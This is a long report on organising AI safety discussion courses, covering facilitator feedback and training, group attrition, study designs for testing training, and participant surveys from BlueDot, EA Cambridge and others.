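Even a good session plan may fail with real participants, but a programme with several groups can test it on some of them first. BlueDot schedules some groups, its lead cohorts, about a week ahead of the others. BlueDot Impact's *What is a lead cohort?* describes them as testers for the readings, exercises and activities. Staff read the testers' comments and usually record their discussions, so that they can change anything confusing or dull before the other groups reach it.

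In March 2024, for instance, the lead cohorts agreed too much on the voting statements, so Jones and colleagues tried different ones during the week. They also clarified the instructions for a tool for browsing the features inside a language model, and most of the confusion about it then disappeared. Jones still wanted livelier statements after the course, so testing a plan early does not guarantee that staff will find a better version in time.

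The Harvard and MIT organisers did much the same in autumn 2022 without recordings. When introductory groups that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to find a clearer text on the same topic before the other groups met. They sometimes gave different groups different readings to see which worked better. They believed this helped keep participants engaged, but published no comparison of the groups.

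A student alignment group can copy this with only two discussion groups that meet on different days, such as Monday and Thursday. The strongest facilitator is a natural choice for the Monday meeting because they can cope when an activity goes wrong. But they may also fix a confusing activity without noticing how much they had to add, and the near-peer facilitator who runs it on Thursday will not be able to do the same. The organiser should therefore ask the Monday facilitator what they changed or explained, as well as how the meeting went.

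### Correcting the facilitator

Lead cohorts mainly improve the materials. If a facilitator talks too much or lets two people dominate the discussion, a better plan for next week will help only a little, so someone has to tell the facilitator about the problem.

Participants are the obvious people to give facilitators feedback. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* sets aside five minutes at the end of most meetings for participants to write down what they learned and what went badly, for the organisers and the facilitator to read. But they write this next to their names in a document that the whole group can read, and few people will use it to tell a fellow student that he interrupts. BlueDot Impact's guide therefore adds a link to an anonymous form at the end of every meeting. In a group of six, the facilitator may still guess who wrote a comment, but the writer does not have to make it in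 front of everyone.

*Week 5* sets aside two minutes near the start of the meeting for feedback from the previous one, so participants can see whether their comments had any effect. The facilitator lists each comment in a table beside something to try this time, then asks whether the group is happy with these goals. For example, a comment that quiet people could not get a word in might be listed beside a plan to hear from everyone once before anyone speaks twice. Participants can also set their own goals at the start of the meeting, such as speaking more or less. However, the facilitator chooses which comments to read out and could omit the most painful one.

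Facilitators can also review their own meetings. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises them to think every week about what went well and what to do differently, and to talk to others about running sessions. This is free, but facilitators cannot correct habits they do not notice. For example, a facilitator may speak for half of a meeting and believe they spoke for a fifth of it.

EA Cambridge also asked facilitators to fill in a form after each session, and after summer 2021 it planned automatic emails to those who forgot. Organisers can quickly learn from a form that only three people came or that nobody understood the second reading. The form is less useful for judging the facilitation, because facilitators fill it in themselves. Organisers can learn more from a short conversation in which they ask who spoke least and what the facilitator did about it.

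Watching the facilitator at work would be more reliable. BlueDot Impact comes close to this, because its staff watch recordings of lead cohorts' meetings and can hear which questions start a discussion. But it states that it makes the recordings solely to improve how it delivers the course, and it deletes them afterwards. After the March 2024 course, Jones concluded that good facilitation matters, especially asking the right questions, and described adding better prompts to the session plans and giving facilitators extra guidance. Both changes helped facilitators in general, but neither gave individual facilitators feedback on what they were doing wrong.

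A student group could arrange observation with little effort by having its facilitators visit each other. With four facilitators, each could attend one colleague's meeting in the second or third week, so that everyone is observed once. The visitor would record who spoke, for roughly how long, and which questions got an answer from more than one person. Participants should know why the visitor is there and be able to object, as they can with BlueDot's recordings. The visitor may make the group more cautious during that meeting, but the facilitator would learn things they are unlikely to learn from a form, and would have most of the term left to act on them.

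### Keeping groups going

A facilitator who falls ill can leave a group without a meeting. After its 2021 round, EA Cambridge considered naming backup facilitators who had agreed in advance to step in if someone became less available. If a programme has five groups meeting weekly for eight weeks, and each facilitator has a 5% chance of missing any given meeting, an average of two of the 40 meetings will have no facilitator. One backup will usually be enough, but there is about a one in six chance that at least two facilitators will be away in the same week at some point in the term. In practice the risk is higher, because students have exams at the same time.

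MAIA assigns two facilitators to each group in term time, so one can cover for the other without a separate rota. If each has a 5% chance of missing a meeting and their absences are independent, both will be away once in 400 meetings on average. The second facilitator also already knows the participants, unlike a substitute. For a student group that cannot find that many facilitators, an organiser who reads each week's session plan is a reasonable backup.

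Participants drop out more often than facilitators do. AI Safety Collab had a 54% completion rate in recent rounds, according to Lili and Dennis. At that rate, a group of ten ends with five or six people, but a group of five ends with two or three, too few for most of the activities. After 2021, EA Cambridge planned to offer the remaining members of such a group places elsewhere and to work out with the facilitator what had gone wrong. It suggested that the facilitator might then join an advanced group as a participant or serve as a backup.

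Moving people has drawbacks. BlueDot disbanded several groups that had become very small on its June 2024 course, and some participants and facilitators told staff they were frustrated that friends were split up or meeting times changed. One group and its facilitator had little warning and no option to continue, which Jones thought was probably a mistake.

In March 2024, BlueDot rearranged all its course groups before the final project weeks, and attendance fell from 74% to 54% between one session and the next. Several facilitators called the reshuffle a mistake, and one said the earlier groups had formed a bond that would have kept people involved. In June, BlueDot kept participants in the same groups, and attendance fell considerably less. But it also introduced project templates and regular progress checks, so Jones could not tell which change had helped.

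Organisers can make merging less disruptive by scheduling two groups at the same time in neighbouring rooms. If both shrink, nobody has to find another free evening, and participants may already have met over dinner. But neither group can then test the session plan before the other uses it, so a campus with four groups might put two on Monday and two on Wednesday.

Organisers can also take over jobs unrelated to discussion, as the Harvard and MIT organisers did with rooms, food and printing. Collecting pizza and printing eight copies of a paper could easily take a facilitator an hour, a large part of their preparation time. This help probably matters most on campuses where facilitators are unpaid and have to reread the paper themselves.

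### Help from outside

Kairos wants the mentors it assigns to Pathfinder organisers to have run a university group, typically for at least a year. For autumn 2025, Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* set out three weekly one-hour calls, followed by a call every month or two. Mentors received $100 for the first three calls and $300 more for continuing through the semester, and Kairos spoke with them for half an hour about once a month. Pathfinder also holds workshops for organisers, including one on facilitating in-person courses, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*.

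Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* (2026) again offered organisers a mentor for the semester, and Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) gave 7 August as the date of the opening event. MIT's introductory fellowship began seven weeks later, in the week of 28 September. If mentors still hold weekly calls, organisers on a similar calendar can get advice on choosing and preparing facilitators before any group meets.

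But a mentor advises the organiser and normally hears about meetings second-hand. If a discussion keeps going badly, the mentor can help only if the facilitator notices and tells the organiser, and the organiser describes the problem accurately. Kairos asks organisers to apply individually and recommends that all of a group's main organisers do so. A facilitator who also helps to run the group could have their own mentor, while one who only leads discussions would depend on the organiser to pass on the advice.

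AI Safety Collab takes over much more of the work. Its winter 2026 round ran for five weeks, from 26 January to 1 March, including an orientation week. Central staff handled applications, scheduling, online infrastructure and facilitator training. Lili and Dennis estimated that local organisers would spend two to ten hours a week on publicity beforehand, then up to three hours a week once the course began, depending on whether they facilitated. ENAIS also planned to deliver the Better Futures Fellowship through AI Safety Collab from 31 August to 1 November 2026, with a separate application form for facilitators, according to AI Safety Collab's *Applications Open* (2026).

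Central scheduling particularly helps small campuses, because a larger pool makes it easier to move participants or find a substitute facilitator. But the local organiser gives up some control, and may know less about how each meeting went than an organiser who printed the readings and ate dinner with the group.

Student organisers can copy BlueDot Impact's discussion documents, facilitator templates and most of its software, and the readings, exercises and session plans from its facilitator training are online. BlueDot does not run that training for other groups, so the materials are most useful on a campus where somebody already knows how to teach facilitation. A first-year organiser with nobody to ask would probably get more from AI Safety Collab, or from a Pathfinder mentor willing to spend one of the first three calls practising a session.

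## What evaluations of facilitator training found

Facilitators like practising sessions, but it is harder to tell whether practice makes them better at leading discussions. An evaluator can measure whether facilitators liked their training, felt more confident afterwards and ran meetings differently, and whether their participants learned more. In AI safety and effective altruism programmes, evaluators have mostly asked facilitators what they thought of the training and how confident they felt. They relied on facilitators' own reports of whether meetings changed, and they did not test participants.

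A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. Facilitators may enjoy a workshop but still talk for half of every meeting. Participants' opinions are not a reliable guide to learning either. Many medical schools use problem-based learning, in which small groups work through cases with a tutor. The review *Does your group matter?* found that students' ratings of these tutors did not consistently predict how much the students learned.

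### Role play

EA Cambridge offered the facilitators of its summer 2021 round a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and practised leading a difficult discussion in a role play. The facilitators' experience ranged from none to extensive, so an hour on the basics probably helped some much more than others. EA Cambridge asked participants to rate their facilitators, but the ratings cannot show whether the workshop helped without a comparison between facilitators who took it and those who did not.

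McCurdy's *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* gives a much fuller account of training about 100 facilitators for EA Virtual Programs, which runs online discussion courses on effective altruism. The facilitators all received written tips and had to attend an online session. Half of the session was role play in breakout rooms, and most of the rest was a presentation.

In each room, one trainee moderated a discussion while the others played types of difficult participants, with scripts to help them. They then reviewed how the moderator had done before someone else took a turn. At first, each turn had five minutes of discussion and three of review. Four trainees wrote that the review was too short, so McCurdy changed the timing to four minutes of each for the next round, and nobody repeated the complaint.

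In training, one person might play a participant who keeps saying "reward model" without explaining it, while another plays one who stays silent. The moderator could ask the first to define the term and the second whether the definition makes sense. During the review, the person who played the quiet participant can say whether the question felt like an invitation or a test, which a real participant would seldom tell a facilitator. Four trainees can each moderate once in 32 minutes, so a campus with four facilitators could do this in an evening.

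Of the 82 trainees who answered a question about the most valuable part of the session, 80 named the role play and the review. The other two chose the part of the presentation on common pitfalls. The trainees clearly preferred practising to listening, but the presentation was at a disadvantage because it repeated much of what they had already received in writing. McCurdy did not observe their later discussions, so the survey cannot show whether four minutes of moderating changed how anyone led a group.

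Of the 70 trainees who suggested improvements, ten wanted more time for role play and four wanted a shorter presentation. Another four wanted more help from the scripts because it was hard to improvise on the topics. Beginners playing an opinionated participant in a debate about AI governance may have the same problem, so it would be sensible to practise on that week's reading or a topic everyone knows. Thirteen of 56 trainees chose a talk on effective altruism and other movements as the least valuable part of the training.

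Four people also asked for a written summary, although McCurdy had already sent one. McCurdy decided to keep repeating the written advice in the presentation because many facilitators would not read it. An organiser who emails a guide to four busy students should probably expect that some of them won't read it either.

An optional session covered common misconceptions and criticisms of effective altruism. Trainees voted for the five they had heard most often, then split into small rooms where one person raised a criticism as a participant might and the others responded. They also had a shared document of suggested replies. Of the 20 people who named the most valuable part, nine chose the discussions and eight chose the document. Three wanted someone to moderate the rooms, three wanted more structure and two wanted more guidance on playing devil's advocate. That last request matters because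 facilitators only practise against weak objections if nobody in the room can argue the critic's side well.

In another optional session, trainees analysed four two-minute videos of acted discussions. Only a few gave feedback, and two of them wanted better acting or more realistic discussions. McCurdy had planned to use clips of real discussions but dropped the idea to protect participants' privacy.

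### The APPLES cycle

In early 2023, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics with long experience of teaching and facilitation, designed training for BlueDot's AI safety facilitators. The training was two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with an hour or two of reading or written exercises as preparation. *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* describes BlueDot's facilitators as experts in the content who needed some skill in teaching and running groups. Near-peer facilitators may also need help with the content, which this training did not aim to provide.

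The two then adapted the training for effective altruism organisers in Australia and New Zealand, and evaluated that version. It had two workshops, each two hours long with one to two hours of preparation. In one exercise, a trainee spent about fifteen minutes leading a discussion of common ways facilitation fails, and then everyone spent a few minutes writing feedback on how the trainee did. In another, one trainee led the group in criticising a learning activity, and a second led the group in redesigning it.

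The course taught a cycle called APPLES, which Saeri and Noetel adapted from an existing guide. The facilitator asks a question, pauses for thought, picks a person, listens to the answer, elaborates on it and summarises what people have said.

Suppose a group has read that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. The facilitator asks what a chatbot might learn from this that nobody intended. She waits ten seconds, then picks Ana, who has been writing. Ana says that people give high marks to answers that sound right. The facilitator listens without interrupting, then adds that a confident wrong answer could score better than a hesitant right one. She asks when a rater would fail to notice the mistake, and Tom suggests a medical question. She summarises that ratings work badly when raters cannot check the answer, then begins again by asking what might help them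 check.

Saeri and Noetel made the cycle less strict than the original and encouraged facilitators to keep asking themselves, "What is our purpose right now?" If the purpose is to find out what people have misunderstood, the facilitator might pick someone who looks puzzled. If she wants disagreement, she might ask who thinks Ana is wrong before giving the summary, because a summary can make a question seem settled.

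Fourteen organisers expressed interest in the course, and Saeri and Noetel invited 11. Nine completed a survey before the course and seven after it. Average confidence rose by about half a point on a five-point scale. The median rating of the course was "very helpful", the highest option, and five of the seven gave it nine or ten out of ten when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

With so few people, half a point means little. The average can also rise without anyone becoming more confident if the least confident trainees skip the second survey. For example, if seven trainees rate themselves 3.5 and two rate themselves 2, the average is about 3.2. If those two skip the second survey and the other ratings stay the same, the average rises to 3.5.

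Confidence is also an imperfect measure of skill, because a trainee might become a better facilitator and yet report less confidence. One trainee who had thought facilitation was easy wrote that the course "proved to me just how much I had to learn". Confidence rose most in managing participants and least in asking questions, which is the first step of the APPLES cycle and probably the most important skill for discussing a difficult reading.

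Three months later, the trainees said they listened more actively, summarised, checked that they had understood people and relied more on the group than on themselves. They also reported that more people took part in their fellowships and book clubs. Most noticed little or no effect on the wider effective altruism community. Three months is long enough for the first enthusiasm to fade, but the trainees knew what the course had tried to teach them, and nobody compared their meetings before and after it.

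Saeri and Noetel doubted that the model would be easy to scale. Some trainees said the most valuable part was how the two leaders made it safe to fail, hear criticism and try again. If so, the choice of leaders matters at least as much as the exercises. A student organiser can easily copy a role play, but may find it much harder to criticise a friend in front of three others, such as by telling her that she answered all her own questions.

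### Training on offer now

The amount of training varies considerably between AI safety programmes. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, an earlier recruitment page for BlueDot's courses, describes two weeks of training before the course. Each week included two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion led by BlueDot staff. The training covered facilitation rather than AI safety. Facilitators received £240 for it, a fifth of their pay for leading one group, so BlueDot evidently thought training was worth a substantial part of the budget.

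BlueDot Impact still publishes a course for facilitators, *Facilitator Training*, which it says teaches both theory and practical skills. Its more recent recruitment notice, *Facilitator*, lists no pay for training. That is reasonable for an organisation that can choose among experienced applicants, but student groups seldom have that choice.

The Center for AI Safety gives facilitators on its course AI Safety, Ethics and Society one hour of training in the week before the course begins. During the course, they have weekly check-ins with staff and a Slack channel for questions, so they get most of their help while they are facilitating. This timing may be sensible, because new facilitators often don't know what to ask until a meeting has gone badly.

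Participants' ratings are a poor way to judge the central training that AI Safety Collab gives its facilitators. At AIS Collab Germany, a related programme that calls its facilitators moderators, participants rated them about 4.3 out of 5 on average in winter 2023 and 4.1 in summer 2024. But only 18 of 63 active participants gave feedback in the winter and eight of 60 in the summer, and people who had left because of a poor moderator were unlikely to be among them. The German organisers recommended more support for moderators and a mid-course meeting where they could share what they had learned.

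### Controlled studies in other subjects

Testing whether training works requires comparing tutors who receive it with similar tutors who do not. The largest such experiments come from Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University. Its volunteer instructors resemble alignment facilitators. In 2021 most had little teaching experience, and each led a weekly one-hour meeting for about ten students, using materials the course organisers had prepared.

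In *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested feedback during the course rather than training before it. Their software transcribed each meeting and counted how often the instructor built on something a student had said. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", the reply "Where did the 70 come from?" counts, but "Okay" does not, because it could follow almost anything. Before the next meeting, instructors could open a private page with their count, examples from their meeting and questions to help them plan.

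All 1,136 instructors had access to the page, but a random half also received a weekly email reminding them to look at it. About 71% of those who received reminders opened the page at least once, compared with 18% of the others. Instructors in the reminder group built on students' ideas 7% more often than the rest. Demszky and colleagues estimated that the increase was 13%, or about one more instance per hour, among instructors who opened the page because of the reminders. These instructors also asked roughly three more questions per hour.

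This is good evidence that feedback can change how volunteers lead a group, because the software measured what they did in their meetings. But the instructors did not talk less, and those without reminders spoke for about 80% of the time, which in an alignment discussion group would be lecturing. Instructors seemed to improve more if they were returning or had already built on students' ideas in the first week. A beginner who learns from feedback that they never build on students' ideas may need someone to show them how.

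The evidence on what students learned is weaker. Those whose instructors looked at the feedback completed about 3.5 percentage points more of the second assignment, compared with a baseline of 53%, but the difference could have been due to chance. There was no clear effect on the third assignment or on attendance, and the course had no final test.

In a later Code in Place experiment, *Does Increased Choice over Learning Topic Improve the Effectiveness of Automated Feedback* (2025), researchers gave feedback to all 583 instructors and let a random half choose its topics. Having the choice made no detectable difference to how instructors taught or used the feedback. Students of the instructors who had the choice attended 3% more sessions, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

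Instructors in that experiment could also complete short training modules or practise on students simulated by a language model. About 43% completed a module and 23% tried the simulation. Students attended most when their instructors had both a choice of topics and some of this extra training. But instructors chose whether to do the training, so attendance may have been higher because keener instructors did more of it. Simulated participants could still be useful to a facilitator who has nobody else on campus to practise with.

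In *Enhancing peer teaching and psychological outcomes in medical education*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a workshop among 122 final-year medical students in China, who each taught six to eight first-years over six sessions. They randomly assigned half of these tutors to the two-hour workshop, followed by repeated observation and feedback from teaching staff and a journal entry after every session. The other half taught from the same session plans without this help.

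On a ten-question test, the first-years whose tutors had the extra help averaged 7.93, against 5.28 for the rest. That gap is more than three times the typical spread of scores within the groups, far larger than expected from a workshop and some feedback. The scores in the better group are also strangely uniform. If the reported standard deviation of 0.31 describes individual students, roughly nine in ten of them must have scored exactly 8. The two groups of tutors differed much less, with average confidence scores of 72 and 69 out of 100. Alignment groups would be unwise to expect anything like this result.

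The design is still worth copying, since Zhang and colleagues tested the tutors' students as well as the tutors. The researchers could not tell whether the workshop or the later feedback mattered more, because the same tutors received both. In their journals, tutors mentioned difficulty managing discussions and low confidence in early sessions. They were also unsure whether what they taught was accurate, and a workshop on asking questions would help little with that.

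More training does not always lead to more learning. *Three different ways of training ultrasound student-tutors yield significant gains* compared student tutors who had taken a course, done an internship or done both. Students in all three groups improved by about nine or ten points on a 28-point scanning test. The study had only 75 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no untrained tutors, so it cannot show how much the training contributed. In a companion study, *Outcomes of three different ways to train medical students as ultrasound tutors*, the 44 tutors themselves also improved by similar amounts whichever training they had.

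Even in medical education, where student tutors are common, many evaluators rely on ratings. *Quality assessment of a training program for undergraduate sonography peer tutors* found few published courses designed specifically for such tutors. In the programme it assessed, learners rated the tutors highly, but the tutors' ratings of themselves stayed about the same on most of the main questions.

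### A trial that student groups could run

No single campus has enough facilitators for a useful experiment, but a consortium such as AI Safety Collab might. It already assigns participants to groups centrally, and facilitators who meet online from different cities are less likely to share their training with the comparison group.

The consortium would recruit facilitators willing to be trained and randomly choose half to receive training before the course. The other half would be trained after it. Everyone would get the same written guide and session plans. The training could consist of two ninety-minute sessions, mostly split equally between role play and review, plus one observed meeting with feedback in the second or third week of the course.

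| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitators liked the training | Anonymous rating and one suggested change | End of the last training session |
| They felt more confident | The same questions each time, comparing only people who answered every survey | Before training, after it and at the end of the course |
| They ran meetings differently | Recordings: the facilitator's share of speaking time, how many participants spoke, and how often the facilitator built on a comment | Weeks 4 and 6 |
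| Participants learned more | Ten-minute written test: explain an argument from the readings and the best objection to it | First meeting and week 6 |

The people who analyse the recordings and mark the tests should not know which facilitators had the training. The test should ask participants to explain arguments rather than say whether they agree with them, because otherwise a facilitator could raise the scores by being persuasive.

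Participants in the same group share a facilitator and influence one another, so eight people in one group provide less information than eight people in eight groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the trial needs roughly

15.7 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / (m × d²)

discussion groups. Here m is the number of people tested in each group, d is the difference in average scores measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues found that ρ was 0.13 for their knowledge test. It could be higher in alignment programmes that group participants by background.

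If four people in each group take the final test, the trial needs about 44 groups in total to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 122 to detect a difference of 0.3. According to AIS Collab Germany, AI Safety Collab placed 236 people in groups in spring 2025, which would make about 30 groups of eight. Two rounds of that size would be enough to detect the larger difference, and four or five would be enough to detect the smaller one.

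Even an effect of 0.3 standard deviations may be optimistic. The possible improvement in assignment completion at Code in Place was about 0.07 standard deviations, although that intervention was an email with a link, which is much weaker than three hours of practice and an observed meeting. A trial with 44 groups could find no difference in test scores even if training had a small benefit worth three hours of a facilitator's time.

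The consortium would learn more from the same 44 groups about what facilitators do. If facilitators' share of speaking time typically varies by about 15 percentage points from one facilitator to another, the trial would probably detect a fall of 13 points, such as from 50% to 37%. Recording two ninety-minute meetings per group would produce 132 hours of audio, which would cost $132 to transcribe at the rate Demszky and colleagues paid. The consortium could make facilitators' share of speaking time the main outcome in the first round and combine the test scores from several rounds.

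Participants who leave would complicate the results. If trained facilitators persuade struggling participants to stay, their groups might score lower on the final test than groups whose weaker members dropped out. The consortium should therefore count attendance as an outcome and offer people who leave a small payment to take the test.

The comparison facilitators could also spend the same three hours discussing the readings with a researcher. Organisers would then learn whether a near-peer facilitator's limited preparation time is better spent on the subject or on running a discussion. But if both groups did equally well, they couldn't tell whether both kinds of preparation had helped or neither had, so the simpler trial would be a better start.

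## What participants say in surveys and interviews

Participants usually rate their facilitators highly, but too few answer surveys for an organiser to tell which facilitators are good. Attendance records cover almost everyone, but people also stop coming because of exams, hard readings or an awkward meeting time. Interviews give the best detail about what facilitators do well, but most interviewees are participants who stayed to the end.

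### The summer 2021 ratings

After EA Cambridge's summer 2021 round, 83 of the 168 participants rated each part of the programme out of ten on a feedback form.

| Part of the programme | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Final project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

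Respondents rated their facilitators higher than anything else on this list, including the discussions those facilitators led. With 83 respondents, a gap of 0.6 points is probably not due to chance. People may judge a volunteer they met every week more kindly than a meeting. Some capable facilitators may also have had groups that were hard to run because the members had little in common.

Facilitators were partly responsible for the low rating for exercises. Some participants skipped the exercises because their facilitator never asked about them, so doing them seemed pointless.

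About 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to discussions, and another 11% felt they could "kind of" contribute. Those who found it harder mentioned knowing less than the others, being more junior, having no strong opinion on the week's topic or struggling with the language. These difficulties arose even though EA Cambridge had grouped people by technical background.

Half of the participants did not answer, and they may have been less happy than those who did. Someone who left in the third week because the meetings were dull had little reason to fill in a form a month or more later. If the non-respondents would have given their facilitators an average of 7, the average for the whole programme would have been 7.7, and if they would have given 6, it would have been 7.2.

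### Judging one facilitator by their ratings

The 28 facilitators led 33 groups, so EA Cambridge received about 2.5 forms per group. With so few, one generous or grumpy participant can change a group's average a great deal. The standard error, which measures how far such an average typically falls from the one a very large number of similar participants would give, is about

1.59 / √2.5 ≈ 1.0 point.

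An average of 8.4 is therefore compatible with a true average anywhere from about 6.4 to the maximum of 10. Even if all the facilitators had been equally good, the lowest of the 33 averages would probably have been around 6 and the highest close to 10. An organiser could not tell from these averages alone whether a facilitator scored well because of skill or luck.

Suppose that facilitators do differ, and that a share ρ of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between them. If k people rate each facilitator, the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences is

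kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.2 and k is 2.5, this share is 38%. The best guess is then that a facilitator whose average is two points below everyone else's is about 0.8 points worse, and that the rest of the gap is luck. If all five members of each group answered, the share would rise to 56%.

An organiser who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two facilitators would need about 40 ratings of each. For each facilitator, that would take eight groups of five, with every participant answering. A student who leads two groups a year, one per term, would need four years.

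Organisers should therefore be slow to drop or promote a facilitator because of one term's scores. Written comments can be useful sooner. If one participant writes that the facilitator answered every question himself, the organiser can visit the next meeting and see whether it's true.

A few of the 2021 groups dwindled to nothing, but small groups can collapse through bad luck as well as poor facilitation. About 71% of participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. If each member of a group of five independently has a 71% chance of attending that often, there is a 15% chance that no more than two of them will. Among 33 groups with equally good facilitators, about five would therefore have two regular attendees or fewer, and about one of those five would have at most one.

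Participants affect one another's attendance, because a meeting of two is less appealing than a meeting of five. If two people drop out early because of exams, the others may follow. A shrinking group is a good reason to talk to the facilitator, but not to assume that the facilitator caused the dropouts.

### What participants valued

After BlueDot's March 2024 course, participants answered an open-ended question about what they had found most valuable. Jones sorted the answers into themes, and many people mentioned more than one.

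| Most valuable part of the course | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Readings and exercises | 63% |
| Group discussions | 50% |
| Other participants | 24% |
| Facilitators | 20% |
| Independent project | 15% |
| Feeling part of a community | 9% |
| Career guidance | 7% |

The one-third figure may understate how much facilitators mattered compared with readings, because someone who enjoyed a well-run discussion would probably praise the discussion without thinking about who ran it. One participant who did mention the facilitator liked being made to think through their own questions before hearing an answer, which others might have described as a good discussion.

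The most common complaint, in 16% of responses, was about technical faults on the course website. A few people thought their group had too few regular attendees. Poor facilitation did not come up often enough for Jones to list it. Jones sent the survey and a reminder to everyone BlueDot had accepted, including those who dropped out. But he did not report how many answered, so the people with the worst facilitators may still be missing from the results.

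For the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact interviewed participants about what made meetings useful. They praised facilitators who let good discussions run slightly over and cut poor ones short. They also liked facilitators who gave them time to think, asked questions of people who had been silent for a while, and summarised points so that the speaker felt heard and everyone else understood. A good icebreaker helped participants learn that the others were beginners too, which made them feel safer saying something that might be wrong.

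A well-prepared near-peer facilitator could do all of this, but participants also praised things that require more knowledge. They were impressed when a facilitator could suggest a paper relevant to the discussion or to someone's project. They liked facilitators who started from what a confused participant already understood and led that person to the right answer. They also appreciated being challenged, for example when a facilitator agreed that AI companies make a certain claim but asked whether it was true.

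Participants sometimes found that nobody else in the group could clear up their confusion, and that the facilitator was the most useful person to ask. Some found pair work less helpful on very technical topics, because their partner might not know the answer either. This is a problem for near-peer facilitators, since pair work is otherwise one of the easiest ways for them to avoid talking too much in a meeting. Facilitators who expect a topic to confuse people could keep the group together or prepare a short written answer for pairs to check.

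One participant wrote questions while reading and sent them to the facilitator before each meeting. The participant found this very helpful but stopped when work became busier. Advance questions would help a near-peer facilitator even more, because the facilitator would have a day or two to look something up or ask a researcher.

Some groups had lively meetings. In others, people hesitated to answer, or the facilitator and participants ignored the instructions for the activities. People who switched groups sometimes felt less connected to their new group and became more reluctant to speak. BlueDot Impact thought that lively meetings depended on who was in the group as well as on the facilitator.

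These interviews have two important limitations. BlueDot Impact interviewed only people who had completed the main part of the course, because none of the dropouts it invited replied. It also used expert facilitators, so participants could not say how they would have managed in a group facilitated by a student who had finished the course a term earlier.

### What participants remembered

BlueDot Impact also asked the June interviewees to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. This was closer to a test of learning than any of the ratings were.

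People compare different responses to the same prompt, and their comparisons give each response a score. Developers train a reward model to predict these scores. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing the chatbot too much.

Most interviewees gave a vague but correct account of how developers train models on human feedback. They knew that developers start with a model trained on internet text, ask people to judge its responses, and use the judgements to make it produce more of what people like. They also understood that the trained model's responses may be flattering or misleading, because people often prefer responses that are pleasant or only look right. But few could explain how the judgements change the model, and only some mentioned the reward model.

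That is a respectable result after eight weeks, and probably enough to follow a newspaper article or a later reading, but it would not be enough to lead a session on RLHF the following term. If people who finish a course remember its technical material this vaguely, those who return as facilitators will have to relearn much of it before each meeting.

The interviews show less about how much the facilitators contributed. Some participants recalled a diagram from the readings when they explained RLHF. Nobody had asked participants to explain it at the start of the course, so others may have already known about it. Most used AI models to help with difficult papers, so they also got explanations outside the meetings.

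Some ideas remained confusing no matter who led the group. In 2021, respondents often said they were still unsure about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, perhaps not the one their developers intended. They were also unsure about outer alignment (whether the goal used in training is what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that goal). One respondent had once thought that this was all "fancy words" for a model meeting situations unlike its training data, but by the end believed there was more to it and was still confused.

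Three years later, BlueDot Impact's interviewees also found inner and outer alignment confusing, even though BlueDot had revised the curriculum and experts led the groups. The ideas may be hard, or the readings may explain them badly. An organiser whose near-peer facilitators report the same confusion should probably look for a clearer reading before looking for better facilitators.

Participants' saying they are confused is not always a bad sign. Several interviewees said that discussing the readings made them realise they understood less than they had thought, which motivated them. A participant who never speaks may learn less yet leave feeling more confident.

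Jones thought that participants on the June course had learned its content very well, but that the course had done only an "okay" job of developing skills such as critical thinking. Participants commonly failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks might be, which Jones blamed mainly on the second session's materials. *Superintelligence Risk Education That Scales*, by the founders of a competing course, Lens Academy, argues that people often finish introductory programmes unable to explain why alignment is hard. Both assessments could be right, because someone can describe RLHF correctly without being able to say why it might fail on a much more capable system.

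### Career plans

EA Cambridge asked its 2021 respondents how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the programme. On average, they said the likelihood had risen from 57.5% to 68%. EA Cambridge put both questions on the final form because applicants might have exaggerated their interest to get a place. But after seven weeks on a course, people may also underestimate how interested they were at the start. Since the average starting likelihood was 57.5%, many respondents were probably seriously considering such a career before they met their facilitator.

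In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe an anonymous survey that the organisers at UBC ran after the first and last meetings of their introductory programme. Participants rated, from one to five, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The average was 3.41 from 22 responses after the first meeting and 3.69 from 16 after the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

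The average could have risen from 3.41 to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind. This would have happened if the 16 people who answered at the end had also averaged 3.69 at the start, and the six others had averaged about 2.7. That is quite plausible, because people with little interest in an AI safety career are the most likely to leave. The survey was anonymous, which probably made the answers more honest but prevented the organisers from matching each person's two answers. A code that only the participant knows, such as the last three digits of a friend's phone number, would have solved this.

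Josh, who also facilitated, did not get the impression that participants were changing their career plans. He had expected the arguments about AI risk to persuade more of them. He suggested that people might need months or years to absorb the arguments, or might think they could not get jobs in the field. The figures come only from the first semester, because he forgot to ask in the second.

At AIS Collab Germany, about a quarter of respondents in both winter 2023 and summer 2024 planned to explore or pursue a career in AI safety. That was four or five of around 18 respondents in the winter and two of eight in the summer. The programme also reported that the share who would not have engaged with AI safety without it fell from about 50% to 25%. This could mean it had begun to attract people who already knew about the subject, but three different answers in the summer would have eliminated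 the drop.

### Why people stay or leave

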